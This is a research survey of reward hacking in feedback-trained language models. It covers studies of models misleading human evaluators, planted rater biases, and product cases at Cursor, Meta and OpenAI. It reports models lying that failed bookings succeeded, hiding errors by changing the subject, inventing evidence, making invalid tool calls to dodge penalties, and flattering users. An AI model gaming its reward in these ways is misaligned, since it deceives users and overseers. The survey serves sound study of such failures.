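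The safety data improved the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which made a harmful model look safer. These tests were also poor at detecting the problem. Training often left the scores unchanged even when all users were gameable, and when only 2% were, the scores did not differ from the starting model's. A model that misbehaves only in response to certain cues will pass a test that doesn't contain them.

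In the second approach, GPT-4o-mini read the conversations before training and vetoed the harmful ones. The researchers tried a simple prompt, a list of principles, a five-point scale with a strict cutoff, and a version that used vetoed conversations as examples of what not to do. Vetoes often reduced the harm, but no version was best in every setting.

In the booking conversations, the vetoes stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge often failed to see that this was harmful. A user would eventually discover a lie about a ticket, but might never realise that the chatbot had changed the subject to avoid reporting an error.

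In the therapy and political conversations, the judge recognised most of the harmful replies, but the model still learned to produce such replies from the borderline cases the judge let through. In most versions, a veto only removed a conversation from the training data, so the model received no penalty for it.

Reading the model's reasoning might not have helped a reviewer. When Williams and colleagues let a trained model reason privately before replying, its reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

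### People judging more persuasive wrong answers

In the main experiment by Wen and colleagues, human raters judged outputs that were either right or wrong. In one task, a language model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test in a set. The language models had about 7 billion parameters.

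For the questions, the researchers trained one policy against a reward model built from human judgments of similar arguments, and another against a general reward model built from users' votes on chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. All three rewards stayed fixed, so nobody judged the policies' new outputs until training was over.

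For each task, the researchers then chose 250 questions or problems and asked people to judge outputs from before and after training, without saying which model had produced them. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each answer, though the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens and would take perhaps 15 minutes to read. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more when they judged correctly.

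| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more correct than before. The last column is the false-positive rate, which Wen and colleagues calculated only for questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

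The evaluators tried just as hard, using the full three minutes for the answers and spending slightly longer on the new programs than on the old ones. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the evaluators in the two question-answering experiments and for nine of the ten programmers. The programming result is the least certain statistically ($p = 0.049$). When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the resulting policy's wrong outputs fooled people far less often.

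Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the trained version's inventions, such as precise economic statistics, were more convincing. Its arguments were also more consistent, whereas the earlier version sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which its faulty programs often passed. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but failed the evaluator's first test.

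#### What another round would have rewarded

Wen and colleagues' evaluators judged a current policy's outputs, so their verdicts can stand in for a batch of fresh labels that nobody used for training. Those verdicts could have exposed the exploits, just as Stiennon and colleagues' raters recognised the bad summaries that came from optimising too strongly.

The error rates show roughly what a new reward model would have learned. If half the answers are right, then

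$$P(\text{approve} \mid \text{right}) - P(\text{approve} \mid \text{wrong}) = 1 - 2e$$

where $e$ is the evaluators' error rate. With the general reward model, evaluators were about 18 points more likely to approve a right answer than a wrong one before training, but only about 4 points more likely afterwards. With the task-specific reward model, the difference went from 14 points in favour of right answers to 17 points in favour of wrong ones.

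In the first case, fresh labels would still have favoured right answers, but so weakly that a preference for confident arguments could easily have outweighed the difference. In the second, they would have favoured wrong answers. These figures are rough because they assume that half the answers were right both before and after training, and because the evaluators judged one output at a time instead of choosing between two. People who compare a right answer with a wrong one might do better, since each answer would make the other's weaknesses easier to notice.

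### A policy that could not read the stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found faults in the training code that make these results much less informative about how strongly standard RLHF with paid raters leads models to mislead people. They describe the faults in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), a post on the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR. They still accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. Carroll also co-led the study of simulated users.

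The code cut off each story after 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened stories and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o answered no in 86–88% of cases. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but no part of the story.

The policy therefore usually had no way to find the right answer, and the reward model had no way to check it. Training could still reward arguments that sounded right. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, each policy learned to give one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

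They then gave the full stories to both the policy and the general reward model. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the learned reward rose with it. The original policy's accuracy had stayed at about 50%, the same as guessing. They found no reward hacking in the corrected run.

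To separate the causes, Chandna and colleagues shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance. They report no reward hacking here either, but they define it as accuracy falling while the reward rises. Wen and colleagues had made a weaker claim, that approval rises without any improvement in correctness, and a policy that earns more reward while still guessing fits that claim. Together, the two runs suggest that a policy learns to answer correctly if it has the necessary information, but may otherwise learn only to sound correct.

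Missing text may also have affected the programming task. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut off at the end because they were too long, and the policy's 384-token output limit may have led it to write dense code that evaluators found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming policy or test the task-specific reward model with full stories. They also did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how convincing people would find the corrected policy's remaining wrong answers.

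The original authors replied that they had deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate supervisors with no time to check a long text, and that judges in earlier experiments had not seen the whole story either. They said that popular training software commonly truncates text and that many companies cannot afford to train on long documents. They stood by their claim that the deception was unintended, but accepted that intention is a matter of degree. They described the trained policy as a "model organism", a system that researchers create to study a fault.

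Their argument about limited supervision has some merit, since people often approve work they haven't fully checked. But the evaluators in their human study had the passage, so the reward model had less information than the people it was supposed to imitate. Judges in the earlier experiments had other help, such as a debate between two models. Limited supervision also doesn't explain why the policy had no access to most of the story. The original paper mentioned neither restriction and presented the training as standard.

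The human measurements are still valid. People who had the passage approved more wrong answers after the model was trained, and using their verdicts as labels would have passed that mistake on. The study does not show that normal training leads to such a policy. Fresh labels could not have fixed the problem either, because a reward model that could not see the passage would have had little way to learn what made an answer right, even if every evaluator had judged correctly.

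### Planting a bias and watching the policy find it

With human raters, it's hard to say when a policy begins to exploit a weakness, because nobody knows all the weaknesses in advance. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by planting one. In their test environment, CHERRL, one language model scores each answer against a written list of criteria, and a second checks the answer for a single irrelevant feature. The policy trains on

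$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha b$$

where $J_{\text{clean}}$ is the first judge's score, $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is not, and $\alpha$ is the size of the bonus, 0.5 in the main experiments. The researchers record both parts separately, so they can see the rewarded score rise while the clean score stalls or falls.

The experiment used Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, trained on instruction-following and health questions. It covered four biases for each subject: toward particular words, phrases of blessing, praise of the answer itself, and a fixed format. The model exploited the bias in six of the eight combinations. It did not learn to add blessings when following instructions or to use the fixed format for health questions, possibly because it rarely did either to begin with.

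In the table, exploitation starts once the gap between the two scores and the feature's frequency among high-scoring answers have both passed set thresholds. The odds ratio measures whether the feature was associated with good answers early in training. It is above 1 if the feature was more common in answers that the clean judge scored well than in the others, and below 1 if it was less common.

| Subject | Planted bias | Early odds ratio | Step at which exploitation started |
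|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |

Within each subject, the policy found a bias sooner if the feature was associated with good answers. The researchers' explanation is that training on quality makes such a feature more common from the start, while a feature associated with poor answers is at a disadvantage. The evidence is suggestive at best, since there were only six runs, and a feature's initial frequency could matter as much as its association with quality. But the explanation fits the five-round experiment in *Alignment Tampering*, where a bias spread because it accompanied better answers.

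Once the policy found a bias, the speed at which it exploited it depended on how easily it could produce the feature. In five of the six runs, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The exception was the fixed format, which Qwen3-4B produced only 66% of the time when explicitly asked for it, compared with at least 95% for the other features. The size of the bonus hardly affected this speed. A developer who checks outputs only every few hundred steps could therefore miss the whole period in which an exploit spreads, which is when fresh comparisons are most informative.

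Rewarding self-praise could do substantial damage. The starting model scored 42.8 on a health benchmark. It scored 47.4 after training with the clean judge and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise.

The second judge scored every new answer throughout training, so its feedback was always on the current policy's outputs. This feedback could never correct the exploit because the judge always rewarded it. Unlike the experiments with an error-free rater, CHERRL shows how amplification unfolds once a rater has a fixed bias. It doesn't show how often real raters have such a bias.

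Wang and colleagues also tested whether an outside observer could find the exploit from training records alone. Their detection agent compared early and late outputs and located the start of exploitation to within 20 steps on average. Monitors that examined each step separately missed the exploitation in three of the six runs. Human raters are in a similar position. They see a few answers at a time and usually have no earlier outputs for comparison, so a habit that is obvious across thousands of answers can look harmless to them.

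### What happens when developers remove one exploit

Once developers have found an exploit, they may add a penalty for it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the best-known bias of reward models, their preference for long answers. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a public reward model and subtracted $\lambda$ points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They did four runs at each of three values of $\lambda$.

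| | No penalty ($\lambda=0$) | $\lambda=4$ | $\lambda=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The penalty made the policy less accurate on open questions, while the confidence it claimed rose slightly. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would miss this and call the penalty a success. Training without the penalty left both open-question accuracy and claimed confidence close to those of the starting model, so the penalty caused the change. The size of the change is uncertain, since the 95% interval for trivia accuracy at the highest penalty runs from 29% to 52%.

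Lamparth and colleagues argue that the penalty redirected the training pressure from length to confidence. Reward models tend to prefer confident answers, and cutting length removes the qualifications that make an answer sound less sure. This is plausible, but the gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, of which only 4 came from higher confidence and 15 came from lower accuracy. Shorter answers might simply have made the policy worse at open questions. The researchers did not directly test whether the policy relied more on sounding confident.

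Their mathematics allows a simpler explanation too. Suppose the features of an answer follow a normal distribution among the starting policy's outputs, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. If a penalty cancels a weight of $g$ on length, then at the optimum the average of another feature $j$ changes by

$$\Delta_j = -\frac{g}{\beta}\,\rho_j$$

where $\rho_j$ is that feature's correlation with length. With $g = \beta = 0.1$ and a correlation of −0.3 between length and confidence, confidence rises by 0.3 standard deviations. The reward for confidence doesn't appear in the formula. Confidence would rise simply because short answers tend to be confident ones, even if the reward model had no interest in it. Likewise, if longer answers tend to be more accurate, penalising length reduces accuracy.

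The correlations in the formula are those among the policy's own outputs, so tests of a reward model on a fixed set of answers do not measure them. Lamparth and colleagues proved this by constructing four starting policies for which every possible score on the fixed answers was identical, even a score that used the true quality of each answer. The same correction worked without side effects for the first policy, raised quality but changed another irrelevant feature for the second, lowered quality and changed another irrelevant feature for the third, and only lowered quality for the fourth. To tell these cases apart, developers have to examine outputs from policies trained with and without the correction, and measure features they were not trying to change.

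They also tested a published length correction on five reward models, each choosing the best of 64 answers to a prompt. Across all prompts, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, which are the only ones that compete, it rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, and several reward models now favoured shorter answers. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to show it had removed one bias without increasing another.

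Removing exploits one at a time is therefore risky even when each correction removes the exploit it targets, because the next round starts from a policy with a different fault, which the developers may not be measuring. For example, when a judge blocked the booking chatbot's lies, the chatbot began to discourage bookings instead.

New human judgments should help here because they concern the policy's own outputs, where the replacement fault appears. Raters who check facts would penalise short, confident, wrong answers, but those who don't might prefer them, and the new labels would then strengthen the fault that the correction introduced. Lamparth and colleagues kept the reward model frozen, so their experiment can't show which would happen.

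### From simulated raters to people

In the experiments with simulated users and planted biases, the researchers decided in advance what the raters would approve, so the results show the effects of that approval but not how common it is. The simulated raters also did not learn from one round to the next, whereas a real user who arrived at an airport without a ticket would probably stop trusting the chatbot's confirmations.

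In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with the people they represented. They started with ratings that 1,500 people had given two years earlier, mostly to answers from models that are now old. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on these ratings, once for the whole group and once with adjustments for each person. Then they had 530 of the participants, from 52 countries, talk to these models and two others without knowing which was which. In a parallel experiment, GPT-4o played each participant.

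The simulated users ranked the four models in much the same order as the people did, but they predicted a person's individual judgments far less accurately than that person's own consistency would allow. They also raised different topics from real users, were much more alike, and were influenced more by an answer's position on the screen. Such users could estimate average approval well and still miss a vulnerable minority, which Williams and colleagues had to add to their simulation by hand.

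The real participants provide some evidence of amplification. They preferred both fine-tuned models to the original, although fine-tuning had made the models more sycophantic, wordier, and more inclined to seek a personal relationship with the user. Kirk and colleagues found that people rewarded these traits, so training on the participants' new judgments would have reinforced tendencies the models had learned from the old ones. But the researchers did not do this training, and they had no outside standard showing that the preferred conversations were worse. They are concerned about harm over a longer period than the conversations lasted.

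The researchers trained only fairly small policies in these experiments, with at most 27 billion parameters, and larger ones might exploit raters either more or less. Qwen3-4B was slow to exploit a format that it found difficult, so a more capable model might have exploited it faster. But a more capable model can also earn approval by being right more often, as Llama 3.1 did once it could read the stories.

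None of these studies trained two copies of a policy on the same number of human labels, one with labels on old outputs and the other with labels on current outputs, and then compared how often each misled people. Williams and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of renewed feedback, but they used simulated users. Their starting model behaved well in most settings, so ratings of its outputs alone would have included few approvals of harmful replies. The later ratings probably caused much of the harmful behavior, but they mainly compared the model before and after training, which can't separate the effect of new ratings from the effect of more training.

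## Products that learn from their own users

Chatbots and coding assistants get feedback from people with a direct interest in good answers. A programmer whose code stops working has good reason to object, so if fresh feedback exposes exploits anywhere, it should do so here. But the published accounts are case reports, mostly by the companies that make the products, and none compares the product with a copy trained on older feedback. They still show who noticed each exploit and what the developers did about it.

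### A reward for accepted suggestions

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models, includes a model called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept with a keystroke. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how the company trains Tab on whether programmers accept its suggestions. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor needs only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next update, so the feedback nearly always concerns the current version of the model.

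In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model gains by showing a suggestion only if the user has more than a 25% chance of accepting it. The real reward also takes account of a suggestion's size and of further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

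The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$). The model had mainly learned when not to make a suggestion, which Cursor wanted because unwanted suggestions are distracting.

### How Composer avoided bad scores

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, reads files, runs commands and edits programs at a user's request, which makes doing nothing a worse habit. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (March 2026), describes how Cursor trains it on users' behaviour. The company collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model, runs a set of tests and releases the result. A cycle takes about five hours, which would allow more than 30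 new versions a week. The data are almost entirely on-policy, meaning that they come from the version being trained, and the researchers expect older data to increase the risk of overoptimisation.

Cursor measured the effect with an A/B test, which compares the behaviour of users given different versions of a product. For Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response times fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error or number of users. They also did not test the same training with older feedback, so the gains could have come from training on users' behaviour regardless of how recent it was.

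They describe two exploits. Composer often has to call a tool, for example to read a file, and Cursor originally discarded any interaction with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. Honest attempts at hard tasks often scored badly, so training made them less likely. Invalid calls were never penalized, so they could become more likely as honest attempts declined. The developers fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

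Users almost certainly disliked the broken calls, but Cursor discarded their reactions along with the rest of the interaction. Collecting new data every five hours could not help while every batch left out these interactions.

The other exploit involved the part of the reward that depended on Composer's edits. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it could not be penalized for code it had not written. Some of these questions are useful, but a quirk in the reward function meant that asking never became less attractive than editing, however many questions the agent asked. Without a fix, the rate of editing would have dropped steeply. Cursor's developers noticed the change through monitoring and rewrote the reward function.

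An agent that avoids risky edits can also look better in a test. Suppose it makes 80 easy edits, of which users keep 90%, and 20 risky ones, of which they keep 40%. Users then keep 80% of all its edits. If the agent replaces half of the risky edits with questions, that figure rises to 84%, although no edit has improved. Jackson and colleagues do not say whether they calculated the persistence figure in their A/B test this way, or whether they ran the test before or after the fixes.

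### Whether an exploit amounts to a bug report

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live use gives a model more to exploit, but they argue that exploits are also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas people trying to get work done will object, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report". They say this holds only if the reward truly captures what users want, which it did not in either of their examples.

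When developers retrain a reward model on new labels, raters' objections can change the policy's rewards. In Cursor's account, developers instead decide how to convert users' behaviour into a reward. New interactions update the agent but not that conversion. If the conversion is wrong, training on new data will repeat the mistake until someone fixes the conversion.

The comparison to a bug report is fair in one respect, because a bug report fixes nothing until a developer reads it and changes the program. The second exploit ended that way, after monitoring brought it to the developers' attention and they changed the reward. Developers also made the change that stopped the broken tool calls, though Jackson and colleagues do not explain how they found that problem. These examples support the view that deployment can reveal exploits to developers, but not that users' feedback removes them.

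It isn't clear that even this required live users. Most of Composer's training takes place in simulated coding sessions, and Cursor finds exploits there in much the same way. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the team watched for new habits during this training. They noticed the agent writing long passages of reasoning into code comments and, at other times, using only the terminal, and they sometimes added rewards to correct such behaviour. According to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026), Cursor said that training a later version, Composer 2.5, on artificial tasks had led to reward hacking, which it found with "agentic monitoring tools".

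Jackson and colleagues don't report any exploit that faded because users reacted badly to it, or any that developers discovered through users' complaints. Either would better support Cursor's claim. They are also describing their own company's product, and they chose two problems that the company had solved.

### Hearts for saying goodbye

Meta's chatbot lets users leave a heart on a message, which the company calls a Love reaction. Users do this for about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million logged messages to predict which ones would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but a different weight on predicted hearts. Meta assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at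 least a million prompts.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of hearts | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

The 28% gain means about 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. Its 95% interval is 19% to 37%, and the smaller gain's is 1% to 19%. Both intervals should probably be wider, because Han and colleagues treated every prompt as independent, although one person may send many.

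The researchers read replies from all three versions and found that training on hearts had made the tone more cheerful. The version with the highest weight sometimes ended conversations for no reason. When a user typed gibberish several times in a row, it replied with a goodbye each time. Replies from both versions trained on hearts also contained about half as many follow-up questions.

In the logged data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, because people often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. The policy learned to say goodbye without having the pleasant conversation first. This looks like a reward-model exploit, since a user has little reason to be pleased when the model cuts them off.

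The goodbyes can explain very little of the overall gain. If they doubled the chance of a heart, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by only about 2%. Most of the other 26 points must have come from something else, probably the more cheerful tone.

Users seem to have liked that tone about as much as the reward model predicted. Its average score rose by 18% and 33% for the two versions, while hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%, which is reasonably close given the wide intervals. Whether hearts measure what users need matters more than this error. The version that earned the most hearts scored 16% lower on helpfulness, as judged by a separate reward model trained on expert annotators' preferences. If the experts were right, training on new hearts would have reinforced the fault.

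New reactions might have corrected the goodbyes, but a missing heart is weak evidence that a user disliked a reply, because 999 in 1,000 ordinary messages get no heart either. Developers need roughly 23,000 messages of each kind to distinguish reliably between a heart rate of 0.1% and one of 0.2%. The most heavily trained version would have said "bye" about 28,000 times in a million replies, so Meta's test might have supplied just enough. Han and colleagues do not report retraining the reward model on those replies.

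Instead, they concluded that developers could limit the problem by giving hearts a lower weight. They also suggested, but did not test, rewarding the policy for hearts only when its reply is helpful. The A/B test alone would not have revealed the problem, because the version with the clearest exploit got the most hearts.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released a model that had done well with users in an A/B test, and withdrew it within days. The model was an update to GPT-4o, which was then the default in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of the company's two post-mortems, gives this timeline:

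- On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing the update, and it finished the next day.
- Over the weekend, staff monitored early use. By Sunday they could see that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions.
- Late on Sunday night, they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation.
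- On Monday 28 April, they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including more recent data and changes to memory. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the combination weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the ratings probably made this worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. In its first, shorter post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

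OpenAI published no data with this diagnosis and did not report training a version without the new reward, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed. The company also does not say which model's answers users had rated. The training is therefore weak evidence about on-policy feedback. The tests before release are more informative, because testers were reacting to the new model's own answers.

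The model generally did well in automated tests on fixed sets of prompts, but none of the tests used for release decisions measured sycophancy. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking with each new model, said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the model, a decision it later called wrong.

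*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, adds detail from interviews with current and former employees. OpenAI had tested a handful of candidate updates on users. They preferred the answers from one, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH prolonged conversations and validated users too readily. Three employees said that this team had set up a chat channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI says its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, so the two accounts differ on how clear the warning was.

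Choosing among candidates in this way is a form of training on user approval, even if the reward includes no user ratings. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them*, an essay on the GPT-4o case, compares it to reinforcement learning, since the company keeps an update if it improves the chosen measure and otherwise drops it. Suppose a company tests five candidates whose popularity and sycophancy are normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.5. The most popular candidate will on average be about 0.6 standard deviations more sycophantic than the typical one. When the company develops its next set of candidates from the winner, the effect can build up over releases.

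### Ratings and public criticism

The A/B users had seen HH's answers and preferred them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT's most vocal users complained about its absurd flattery right away after the full release. One of them mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it "has potential".

A person who rates an answer has usually asked a sincere question and is judging praise of their own idea. The user with the cereal cafe, however, was testing the chatbot and knew that the idea was bad. Anyone who read the exchange later could judge it with no stake in the compliment. This fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that independent raters would reward sycophancy less than the people who write the prompts do. A public complaint can also name the fault and give an example, and a few good examples may persuade a company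 to act, while a few thumbs down barely change an average.

The two kinds of exposure overlapped that weekend. OpenAI says it was monitoring user feedback along with other signals, so the ratings may have helped to reveal the problem, but it has not published how they changed. The fixes all came from developers, who rewrote the system prompt, restored an older model and began adding tests for sycophancy to the release process. Another round of training on the A/B users' preferences would probably have made the model more flattering, unless those users had since grown tired of the flattery.

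The late-March version that OpenAI restored after public criticism was also sycophantic, though less so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering, and the March version was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI went back no further because it did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. At the time, the company was not searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. The reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. The reporters do not link each case to a particular version, and a list of cases cannot show how many of the crises sycophancy caused.

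In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder and said they felt they had lost a friend. In October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Developers who correct a model may therefore keep facing pressure from the same user preferences that made the correction necessary.

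### When users prefer advice that serves them badly

The GPT-4o case doesn't show whether users in general prefer sycophantic answers or only the small group in OpenAI's test did. Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues studied this in an article in *Science* in March 2026. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), they first gave 11 language models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, questions about conflicts between people. These included 2,000 prompts based on posts to a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts where other members had agreed that the poster was in the wrong.

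The models affirmed the user's position 49% more often than people did on these posts and on general requests for advice. This difference is relative, so if people had sided with the user in 40% of cases, the models would have done so in about 60%. When other prompts described harmful actions, including deceitful and illegal ones, the models endorsed the actions 47% of the time.

The researchers then had more than 2,400 participants discuss a conflict with sycophantic and non-sycophantic chatbots. Some discussed a dilemma based on the Reddit posts, while others described a conflict of their own. Participants trusted the sycophantic chatbot's answers more and were more willing to return to it with similar questions. It also left them more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your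 relationships* adds that participants preferred the flattering models even when the advice was bad.

Participants rated the two kinds of chatbot as equally objective. The models rarely told users directly that they were right and often expressed approval in neutral, academic language. In one test, a user had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed, and the model described this as unconventional but apparently motivated by a genuine wish to understand the relationship. According to ScienceAlert, the results did not change when the researchers made the tone of the advice more neutral but kept its content the same. Removing lavish praise, the most obvious fault in the GPT-4o update, may therefore leave much of the harm in place and make it harder to notice.

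The study suggests that, for this kind of advice, users prefer a sycophantic answer more than half the time, so training on new ratings would amplify sycophancy. But Cheng and colleagues did not train a model on their participants' preferences, and the 11 models' high rate of affirmation could have causes other than user feedback. Still, this preference came from real people, unlike the preferences that researchers had given their simulated users.

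The standard of good advice is less certain. For the Reddit dilemmas, it is the verdict of strangers who heard only one side of the story. In the participants' own conflicts, some people may have been right not to apologise. The clearest evidence that the preferred answers served people badly therefore comes from the Reddit dilemmas, and it depends on trusting the forum's judgment. Participants also reported only what they intended to do, and a user whose relationship later suffers might rate such advice differently.

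### Exploits without a case report

The exploits that Cursor, Meta and OpenAI reported were easy to spot once someone looked. A broken tool call produces an error, a falling edit rate appears on a chart, a word search finds "bye", and absurd praise spreads quickly on social media. An exploit that pleases users, improves the company's metrics and involves no telltale word gives nobody a reason to investigate, so it never becomes a case report.

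Developers' reports of exploits can be badly misleading because they include only the exploits developers notice. Suppose conspicuous and inconspicuous exploits are equally common, and developers notice 80% of the conspicuous ones but only 5% of the inconspicuous ones. About 94% of the exploits they report will then be conspicuous. Someone who read only these reports would conclude that exploits are usually easy to notice, although more than half of all exploits would still be undetected.

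The same selection also leaves out cases where user feedback worked. If a version of Tab began to show useless suggestions, users would reject them, and an update a couple of hours later could make them rarer before anyone at Cursor noticed, leaving no incident to describe. These accounts include only fixes made by developers, partly because a correction that happens through training alone is hard to write about. Cursor could be right that users' reactions stop many exploits early, even though neither of its examples shows this.

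Companies also decide what to publish. OpenAI explained itself after public embarrassment, while Cursor and Meta picked their own examples, so the cases can't show how common exploits are or what share of them users' feedback corrects. Stored outputs from successive versions of a model might show this. If a habit became common and then faded without any change to the reward, the instructions or the data processing, users' feedback alone may have corrected it. None of the three companies describes looking for such a habit.

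## How the balance changes as models become more capable

As a model becomes more capable, it may find better exploits, but it also does more tasks properly and has less to gain from exploiting its raters. Most of the evidence so far concerns one model at a time, so it can't show which effect is larger. Researchers need to know whether raters approve a larger or smaller share of a model's exploits as the model improves.

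### When an exploit earns more than honest work

Four things influence the answer:

- how good the policy is at finding exploits
- how good raters are at recognising them
- how easily the policy can earn approval by doing the task properly
- how much of the work raters see

A simple model shows how they combine. Let $a$ be the chance that an honest attempt succeeds, and suppose raters approve honest successes and reject honest failures. Let $v$ be the chance that a rater looks at the part of the work that would reveal the exploit, and $k$ the chance that the rater then recognises it. Raters approve the exploit with probability $1 - vk$, so it earns more approval than honest work when

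$$1 - vk > a$$

The policy's skill at finding exploits is not in the formula, but it determines whether training ever discovers one. The table uses invented values.

| | Honest success ($a$) | Rater looks ($v$) | Rater recognises ($k$) | Exploit approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, short task | 50% | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Stronger model, same task | 90% | 100% | 40% | 60% |
| Stronger model, long task | 50% | 50% | 40% | 80% |

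The stronger model's exploits are harder to spot. Honest work still earns more reward on the short task because it nearly always succeeds, but the exploit earns more on the long task. A new model can therefore behave better than its predecessor on the old tasks and worse on the harder ones that people start giving it.

Raters' overall error rate can fall even as they approve a larger share of wrong answers. Suppose raters approve every right answer. If a model is right half the time and raters approve 30% of its wrong answers, they misjudge 15% of all answers. If its successor is right 90% of the time and raters approve 60% of its wrong answers, they misjudge only 6%. The share of wrong answers they approve has doubled, and that share determines what the model learns on tasks it can't yet do.

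### Early experiments on scale

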